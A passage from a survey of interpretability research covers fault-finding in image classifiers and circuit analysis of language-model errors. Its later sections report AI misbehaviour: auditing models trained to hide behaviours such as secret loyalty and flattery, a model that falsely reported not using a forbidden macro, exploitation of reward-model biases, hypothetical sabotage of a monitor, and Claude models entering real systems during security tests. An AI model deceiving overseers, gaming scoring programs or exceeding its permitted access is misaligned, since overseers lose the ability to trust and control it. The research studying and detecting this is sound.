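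They then used nine synthesis tools to make pictures for each trojan. For each tool, a hundred people saw the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time on average. Another hundred people saw the pictures from all nine tools and did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool succeeded on the style trojans.

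The test was also easier than a real search. The researchers gave the tools the class that each trojan produced and, if the trojan affected only one class of photograph, that class too. Participants had a list of triggers that included the right one. An engineer looking for unknown faults would have to consider all 1,000 classes without such a list.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) asked entrants to name four secret triggers without a list of candidates, given the class that each trigger made the network predict. Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries also set a new record on the original test, though style trojans remained hard to find.

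Both successful entries compared the network with a version that had no trojans. One of them, TextCAVs, tests a network's sensitivity to thousands of words, and its creator looked for words that affected only the trojaned version. Comparing the two versions is a good way to check whether someone has tampered with a known network, but it is less useful for faults learned from ordinary training data, because there is usually no faultless version to compare with.

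### From a group of errors to a description

Another approach starts with the classifier's mistakes and looks for what they have in common. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, took visual features from a second, more robust network and found those whose presence or absence was associated with poor performance. They visualized each feature to help people understand what it meant.

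Later tools were designed to describe the shared property in words. Domino, for example, uses a model trained on images and captions, which represents both as points in the same space. It groups misclassified images that lie close together and selects a description that lies near the group. Rezaei and colleagues found that images with many attributes in common can lie far apart in such a space, and that neighbouring images may share no attribute a person would name. A cluster can therefore get a fluent description that doesn't fit it.

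Their method, PRIME, reverses the order. A tagging model first labels everything it recognises in each image, such as "snow" or "branch". PRIME then searches for sets of tags S, within a class c, on which accuracy A is low:

A(S) ≤ A(c) − a, and A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b for every tag t in S

Here, a is the smallest drop in accuracy that counts as a failure. The second condition removes redundant tags by requiring accuracy to recover by at least b when any one tag is dropped. For instance, a classifier recognised 86% of apes overall but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". Accuracy was higher for apes with only one or two of the three tags.

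Each class has about 100 tags and a set can contain up to four, which gives roughly four million possible sets per class, so some will look hard by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions on new photographs and found that images matching them were difficult there too. They also used an image generator to create scenes from some of the descriptions, and the classifier did worse on these than on scenes it should have found easy.

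A PRIME description doesn't identify the cause of the errors. The classifier may miss black apes on branches because few appeared in its training data, because a dark animal is hard to make out among leaves, or because it associates branches with some other animal. Each cause would need a different fix. PRIME also can't describe a failure if the tagging model has no word for it.

### Does the description fit the model?

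*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from groups of errors. The errors were natural mistakes, not planted ones, made by a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computing students looked at groups of up to 20 images, selected by Domino, by a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or at random from the network's errors. For each group, they described the kind of image on which the network did badly.

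The researchers then collected other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those images than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

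Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. With either tool, descriptions that matched more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two tools.

The way the tools select images can explain this. Suppose a network misses 30% of all trains, including 60 of 200 trains in snow. A tool that looks for groups of errors may return 20 of those 60. Someone who sees 20 missed trains, all in snow, will naturally blame the snow. The description fits every image in the group, but the network misses trains in snow no more often than other trains. To find that out, the person has to look at the snowy trains that the network detected.

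People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and for 75% of the groups from the two tools, at least one description differed from the others. Several participants asked for more images, and one wanted to check a description against them before submitting it. Johnson and colleagues recommend building that check into the tools and suggest showing people examples that contradict their description.

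### How practitioners look for faults

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine-learning practitioners examine a classifier for ten bird species. The practitioners had saliency maps, lists of features the classifier seemed to use, notes on what an ornithologist would look for, and a table showing which species it confused.

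Some of the planted faults caused visible mistakes. For example, the training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed mostly red males, so the classifier misidentified the yellow females. Other faults led the classifier to right answers for bad reasons, as when it recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them.

The practitioners found 3.5 faults on average and often proposed specific repairs, such as treating male and female grosbeaks as separate classes. But they usually started from the table of confusions, which shows only mistakes. They didn't think to look for correct answers reached for bad reasons unless the researchers prompted them, though some came across one while investigating something else. Others noticed "water" or "branch" in the list of features and realised that neither should identify a bird.

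The explanations also led some people to faults that weren't there. Some assumed that the features the map highlighted must be good if the image was correctly classified and bad if it was misclassified. One practitioner decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked at more species and took them as confirmation without examining which colours or species were involved. Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group working without explanations, so their study is better evidence of how people use these tools than of how much the tools help.

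### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Most of these experiments used planted faults, and a tool might do better or worse on natural ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from such tests might not transfer to real debugging. Casper and colleagues suspect natural faults are harder to find, because implanting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. They regard their benchmark as a basic check that a tool should pass. The classifiers that Adebayo and colleagues called faulty in 2022 also depended very strongly on their signals, changing their answers at least 85% of the time.

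In another respect, natural faults may be easier to find, because background knowledge can suggest them. A person who knows that gila woodpeckers live in deserts might ask whether a classifier relies on the cactus, but nothing about cicadas would make anyone think of forks. Johnson and colleagues' results with natural errors were also mixed, which makes it less likely that planting alone explains the tools' failures.

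Researchers can also confirm a natural fault by experiment once a tool has suggested it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) identified concepts that a classifier trained on ordinary photographs seemed to associate with the wrong classes. Adding one of these concepts to a picture made the classifier less likely to recognise what the picture showed and more likely to report something that wasn't there. Researchers use the same test for planted signals, but this classifier had learned the associations without anyone planting them.

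### Letting a machine suggest the suspects

Recent tools reduce the need for a person to think of the fault first. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model list as many reasons as it can why a vision model might fail at a task. *What could go wrong?* (2024) describes failures on road scenes with phrases such as "taken at night" or "with mud on the road". In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent investigates which visual attributes a classifier relies on and reconsiders its conclusions over several rounds. On 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance, it consistently did better than systems without this reconsideration step.

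Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in models that rank images by how well they match a text query. A second model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts the things each caption mentions. For each of these things, e, they calculate

Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images that mention e − share of all images that mention e

One model ranked smiling people higher when it searched a collection of faces for "good". When it searched for "person", the share of Asian women among its top results was 19 percentage points higher than in the collection. The researchers could check 15 such associations on a second collection, and 14 went in the same direction.

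The captions don't have to be accurate. If the captioning model mentions e in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed Δ(e) = (α − β) × true Δ(e)

The method therefore gets the direction of the association right whenever α is greater than β, provided both rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. But if the captions never mention a blurred background, α and β are both zero and the method finds nothing. Someone also has to decide which associations are faults, since a high Δ may only reflect what the query means.

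In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) search inside the network instead. They train a second network to represent the first one's computation as links between recognisable concepts, and flag possible shortcuts by comparing the strength of a link with how often its two concepts occur together. To check the links, they ablate the ten concepts that seemed most important to a class. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in one network, but only from 76% to 62% in another. The test shows that the network uses these concepts, but it can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate features, because a network uses both.

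*ProbeAgent* (2026) automatically tests proposed causes of failures in AI agents that carry out tasks. It creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context, then runs the same agent to see whether the mistake recurs. The paper reports 1,244 explained failures collected this way, grouped into 536 descriptions.

AI agents have also become good at repairing image classifiers. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), agents tried to fix 42 networks that researchers had modified, including 13 image classifiers. They had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network for each repair. A score of 0% meant the result was no better than the modified network, and 75% counted as solved. On the image classifiers, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 96.5% and its GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 59.8%. Unlike the engineer with the knee X-rays, however, the agents already knew that something was wrong with each network.

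## Does a circuit that explains right answers also explain wrong ones?

A circuit is a claim about how a model carries out a task, so it should also explain the model's mistakes on that task. Researchers have rarely checked this. They often discard prompts the model gets wrong, or average a circuit's score over all prompts, most of which the model gets right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with their models separately on right and wrong answers. Most of the circuits matched the model much better when it was right than when it was wrong.

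### Finding the other name

Their main example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it handles a task that Mueller and colleagues later put in their benchmark. In one prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the model has to complete the sentence "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The model ranked the right name above the repeated one (here, "John") on 99.3% of such prompts.

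Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier words in the text to the current position. The circuit works in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer the next group away from "John".
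3. The name movers copy the name they attend to, now "Mary", to the output.

A few other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the remaining network kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name.

The circuit explained the model's correct answers, but it also suggested a way to make the model fail. It identifies the giver by detecting a repeated name, which doesn't work if both names appear twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model wrongly preferred "John" on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that some heads behaved on the new prompts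 in ways they had not analysed.

The model also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts, where only one name is repeated and the three steps should work. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already found ordinary prompts on which the circuit's output was very different from the model's. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suspected that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts, but they didn't examine the model's right and wrong answers separately.

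### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They tested the circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the other prompts, and compared each circuit's choice with the model's choice:

correct agreement = P(circuit and model choose the same answer | model is right)

error agreement = P(circuit and model choose the same answer | model is wrong)

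The task allows only two names as answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error must have given the right name. The table shows the results of replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations. The third column uses the same kind of score as that benchmark, with the full model scoring 1.

| Circuit | Size | Average preference for the right name | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
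|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Automated methods found the last three circuits. ACDC removes connections that make little difference to the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three select connections to match the model's output probabilities, including on prompts where the model was wrong, so their objective did not favor right answers. Even so, each circuit reproduced fewer of the model's errors than a coin toss would have.

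Errors are so rare in this task that an average over all prompts barely registers them. For the hand-built circuit,

overall agreement = 0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% ≈ 98.75%

The circuit misses about 750 of the model's 884 errors, but this lowers its agreement with the model by only three-quarters of a percentage point. A rule that always chose the right name would agree with the model slightly more often, on 99.1% of prompts, even though it would reproduce none of the errors and contain no information about how the model works.

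The figures depend on the type of ablation, as circuit scores generally do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. When Zhang and colleagues replaced averages with activations from a prompt with three different names, the hand-built circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to about 91%. With constants chosen to keep the output as close as possible to the model's, it reproduced 10% of errors. Under all three types of ablation, all four circuits agreed with the model far more often on correct answers than on errors.

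### Rare errors and close calls

One possible explanation is that the automated methods had too few errors to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested this on science questions from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which Google's Gemma-2 2B often gets wrong. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched only 54.4% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80.3% of its right ones.

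They ran ACDC again on the names task, giving errors half of the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Since the model is right on more than 99% of these prompts, this change would lose about 30 matches on right answers for every match gained on errors. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to find the circuit gave a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

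A more serious objection is that errors tend to be close calls. If the model scores one answer only slightly above another, the disturbance that ablation always causes can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had about the same margin. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, this removed the gap. A circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers, but on only 46.7% of the paired right answers, compared with 54.9% of errors. In this case, the circuit's low agreement on errors may mean only that it is unreliable on close calls.

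On the names task, the gap remained. The hand-built circuit matched 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the close errors. Random disturbance would reverse both at similar rates, so the ablation must have removed something that pushed the model towards the wrong name.

A circuit can match a model's wrong answers as often as its right ones. In one example, a small model read the definition of a Python function and a partial description of its arguments, then had to name the next argument. It chose among 14 names and was wrong on 35% of prompts. A circuit found with EAP-IG matched 65.6% of the model's right answers and 69.4% of its wrong ones, even though matching an error meant choosing the same wrong name out of 13. The circuit still missed about a third of each.

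The gap can also be small because correct agreement is low. For a hand-built circuit on the same task, changing the type of ablation narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both agreement figures and the gap for circuits of several sizes. The full model reproduces all its own errors, so high error agreement is more informative for smaller circuits.

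### Restoring the missing heads

If the hand-built circuit lacks whatever pushes the model towards the wrong name, adding the right components should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each the output of one attention head at one position in the prompt. They scored each extended circuit roughly as follows:

score = error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − a small charge for each addition

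The researchers used gradients to find promising additions, then measured their exact effects, alone and in groups. The final version had 63 additions to the original 26 heads. They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| Original with 63 selected additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |
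| Original with similar random additions | Not given | 17.3% to 41.3% |
| Original with a fixed bonus for the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.4% |

The last two rows rule out simpler explanations for the improvement. Adding random heads also helps, because a larger circuit has more in common with the full model, but the best random set reproduced little more than half as many errors as the selected set. The extended circuit might also just choose the repeated name more often in general. To test this, the researchers gave that name a fixed bonus in the original circuit, large enough to cause the same loss of correct agreement, but this reproduced few errors. The selected heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

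The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did, but 106 fewer of its right answers. Overall agreement with the model therefore rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%, so a researcher looking only at that figure would see almost no difference between the two circuits. The extended circuit did slightly worse on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, where its agreement on right answers was 0.85 points lower than the original's, a larger drop than the half point the researchers had meant to allow.

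### Why Courtney gets her own bone

Zhang and colleagues then asked how the restored heads produce the 137 recovered errors. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The model wrongly chooses "Courtney", while the original circuit correctly chooses "Sara".

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier word. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that word. The researchers found that the original circuit was missing one computation that changes the name movers' queries and another that changes their keys.

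The first begins with the object, a word such as "bone". Some of the restored heads carry information from this word and change how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "Courtney" less effectively. When the researchers put only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

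To test the role of the object, they replaced what the restored heads read from its position with what those heads would read if the object were a snack. The extended circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much, but not all, of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads.

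The second computation changes how the model represents the right name. Five heads in the first layer act at that name's position, and later layers build on their output. As a result, the name's key becomes a worse match for the name movers and a better match for the negative name movers, which lower the name's score. Putting the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys at other positions reproduced none.

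This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the object matters, although the three-step account doesn't mention the object. But Zhang and colleagues could not say why a bone causes errors, so finding out whether a key or a kiss would also lead to the wrong name still requires testing it. The explanation identifies a path through the network and a way to block it, but does little to help predict further errors. About a quarter of the 225 errors lack even this kind of explanation.

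Zhang and colleagues describe error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, it has left out something that produced the error. But a circuit that gives the same wrong answer may do so for a different reason, just as many circuits can compute the same logical function. Adjusting the output can also raise error agreement without changing the circuit. On science questions, adding a fixed amount to the score of each answer letter raised one circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8%.

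The test has so far covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters and single-token answers chosen from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues also left out two of the benchmark's tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other. As models improve, researchers may need far more prompts to collect enough errors. It is also unclear how to define agreement for a long answer that is partly wrong.

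### Sums and how models check them

Other researchers have started from a model's successes and then asked why it sometimes fails. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit Llama-3 8B uses for arithmetic, using only problems it got right. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such problems. Inside it, they found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it, but no general procedure like the one children learn. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Together they make 158 the most likely answer.

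This suggests two ways for the model to fail. Too few neurons may apply to a sum, or those that do may support the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first idea. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, which favours the second. The researchers measured support only for the right answer, so they can't say why the model gives a particular wrong answer.

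In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had more success with a different failure. They asked four small models to judge short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples". Some solutions had a mistake in the sum or the final sentence. They traced the circuits using only examples that the models judged correctly. In every model, the circuits relied on attention heads that check whether the digits of the results in the sum and the final sentence match.

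If the models depend on matching digits, they should miss a mistake that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and they did. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of such cases correctly, where a case counted only if the model also accepted the version without the mistake. When the researchers replaced the activations of six of these heads with those from a solution containing a mismatch, the model began to notice the repeated mistakes. Changing six other heads did not have this effect.

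All four models got every sum right when they had to produce the answer themselves. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the matching takes place in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct result only from later ones, so the check ends before the correct result is available to it. When they added activations from layer 22 of Qwen to layer 1 at the next digit, its accuracy on repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points, and it still detected mistakes in the sum alone nearly as well as before.

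This explanation predicted which errors would occur and led to a change that removed most of them, although only for single-digit additions in models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. It could do so because the same process produces both the successes and the errors. The heads compare digits in both cases, which is the wrong test when both numbers are wrong. On the names task, by contrast, the ordinary errors depend on heads that the circuit leaves out, so studying the circuit more closely would not have revealed them.

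### Keys and harmful intentions

Researchers can also start from the errors and look for features that accompany them. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on 300 prompts about names. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave away "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. One sparse autoencoder feature was far more active on failures than on successes, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys. One possible explanation is that the model may have confused house keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

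Removing the feature did not improve accuracy on the prompts about keys, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature therefore predicts failure well but, at least by itself and in that layer, does not cause it. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with four other random samples of prompts, the model still did badly on prompts about keys, but different features ranked highest. The failures may not involve the wrong name. The model had to produce the right name as its next word, so an ordinary continuation such as "gave the keys to the" counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, which is one reason their error rate is much lower.

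In a preliminary study, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a feature that passed the same kind of test. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. They considered three explanations:

- The model comes to believe the wrong answer. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so this is unlikely for most questions.
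- The model selects the right answer and reverses it at the last moment. The attention heads that normally select the right answer no longer reliably attended to it, so the problem arises earlier.
- Refusal interferes with the selection. The researchers found a feature that is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. Together with features that detect harm, it reduced these heads' attention to the right answer.

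Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the errors. The rest of the mechanism is less clear. If harm detection draws attention away from the right answer, suppressing the harm feature on the right answer should also raise accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that detecting harm may involve several features spread over many layers.

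The explanation also covers only the model's internal workings, not how training led to the errors. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Something in the assistant training must have produced the errors, but the researchers don't know which training examples were responsible, or whether the training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

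## Can investigators say why a language model misbehaves?

Suppose a language model, while working on a company's software, adds a security flaw to the program that monitors the model. It may have been scheming, which means pursuing an aim it hid from its developers, or it may have been confused and made an ordinary programming mistake. Either way, someone has to repair the code. If the model was scheming, the company should also stop using the model, search its earlier work for sabotage and warn other developers. If it was confused, these steps would be expensive and do little to prevent the next mistake.

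Detecting the flaw doesn't settle how to respond to it. A probe like those for reward hacking could flag the edit, but its score wouldn't explain why the model made it. An investigator has to find out what caused this one action, which is a much smaller job than explaining the whole model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to practical problems of this kind that year, after more ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering.

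### Ten guesses at a hidden behaviour

Researchers can test investigators of language models the way they test explanations of image classifiers, by planting something for them to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, making up citations, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a particular country. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a milder method for half and a more thorough one for the rest.

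The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
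| Unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Results from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Chat alone was enough for the agent to identify behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The auditing program's results lowered the agent's overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. The agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs with the results, compared with 17 without them.

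With the best tool, the agent's success rate averaged 58.0%, but it was much higher on models trained with documents than on those trained with conversations. On the models trained with documents, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs after the milder training against confession and 83% after the more thorough kind. These figures imply an average of about 31% on the models trained with conversations, so testing only on the first group would have made the problem seem nearly solved.

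Tools that read or change a model's activations helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. Tools that helped on the easier models often made the agent worse on the harder ones, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

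Some tools produced informative results that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found three main reasons: the agent used the tool too little, couldn't tell the relevant results from the noise, or saw the relevant results but didn't form the right hypothesis from them. Developers of such tools usually don't have the resources to run a full set of audits for every design change. They check whether the output is informative instead, so they may choose a tool that doesn't help an investigator.

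The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly report a problem in a harmless model. It also had ten guesses, and a company given ten different guesses about its model would still have to find out which was true.

The benchmark also scores the agent for naming a behaviour, not for finding its cause, so an agent that guessed "opposes AI regulation" succeeded even if it had no idea how the model came to oppose it.

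### Turning activations into text

Investigators would have an easier job if they could read a model's activations as ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for this. It consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation, a writer and a reader, which the researchers train together:

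1. The writer receives an activation from the original model and produces a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reader receives only these paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the writer's reward. The reader also learns from the difference between the two.

If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is

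variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Scores range from 0, for text that carries no information about the activation, to 1, for text that allows a perfect reconstruction of it. The researchers first trained the writer to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model might be processing at the end of a passage. This produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

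The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers reworded the paragraphs, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one investigation, the tool led researchers to a likely cause in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the tool's text referred to Russian even before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the text kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned any other. The researchers suspected that the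 training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They later found such examples, which is good evidence for their explanation, although retraining the model without those examples would be a more direct test.

In a case similar to the question about the security flaw, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which could look like an attempt to deceive the user about the tool's result. According to the autoencoder's text, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features on the output, confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The autoencoder's text also mentioned deception, but only when the model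 wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The second conclusion has less support because it depends on when the text mentioned deception.

The autoencoder's text can also point towards deception. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a programming task despite instructions not to, then added a line stating that it hadn't used one. Its written reasoning didn't discuss this, but the autoencoder's text described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

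The researchers tested whether such text reflects something that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and applied the corresponding change to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

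### Finding one motive behind many habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit in which the auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that a model knew its odd habits exploited biases in the programs that score AI answers. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, put chocolate in recipes and avoided recommending doctors, among dozens of other habits. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional research paper that listed 52 biases these scoring programs shared. The model then learned to exploit 47 of them. Naming the habits alone did not count as success.

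Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found text describing this as a known bias. The autoencoder helped the auditor connect the habits to their common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

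A simple search worked well when the auditor knew where to look. Auditors who could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost at once by searching for "reward model". The autoencoder didn't help this group. Auditors who could search all the data did worse, because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages and mainly searched those.

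The autoencoder's success also has two possible explanations. The writer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. It may have decoded the motive from the activation, or it may have decoded only the chocolate and added the motive from its own weights. In either case, the text can help an auditor find out what information the model contains. But explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires knowing that the motive was active at that moment.

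### How wrong can the text be?

The writer often makes things up. For example, it claimed that a passage about Korean historical records cited a particular set of royal annals, which the passage didn't name. False claims remained about as common throughout training. Claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too unreliable for checking individual claims.

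These checks work because the researchers can compare the text with the passage, but they have no such record of what a model was computing when it answered. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic therefore advises investigators to look for themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

One indirect check is to change something that should affect the model's internal state and see whether the text changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that a model recognises a test. The text showed these signs on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs usually became less frequent and never became more frequent. This supports using the text to compare tests, but the researchers caution that the 26% figure does not estimate how strongly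 the model suspects it is being tested.

The tool also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so investigators have to choose which words of a long transcript to use it on.

### The same offence for different reasons

In 2026, Anthropic investigated serious misbehaviour that nobody had planted. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets and retrieve secret information. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

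Anthropic's explanation of three cybersecurity incidents changed as it learned more. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described Claude as having mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On this account, the main failure was in the setup. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added two faults in the models themselves, one of which was motivated reasoning. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the original claim about what Claude believed. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It also reported a fourth incident, which it has examined less closely.

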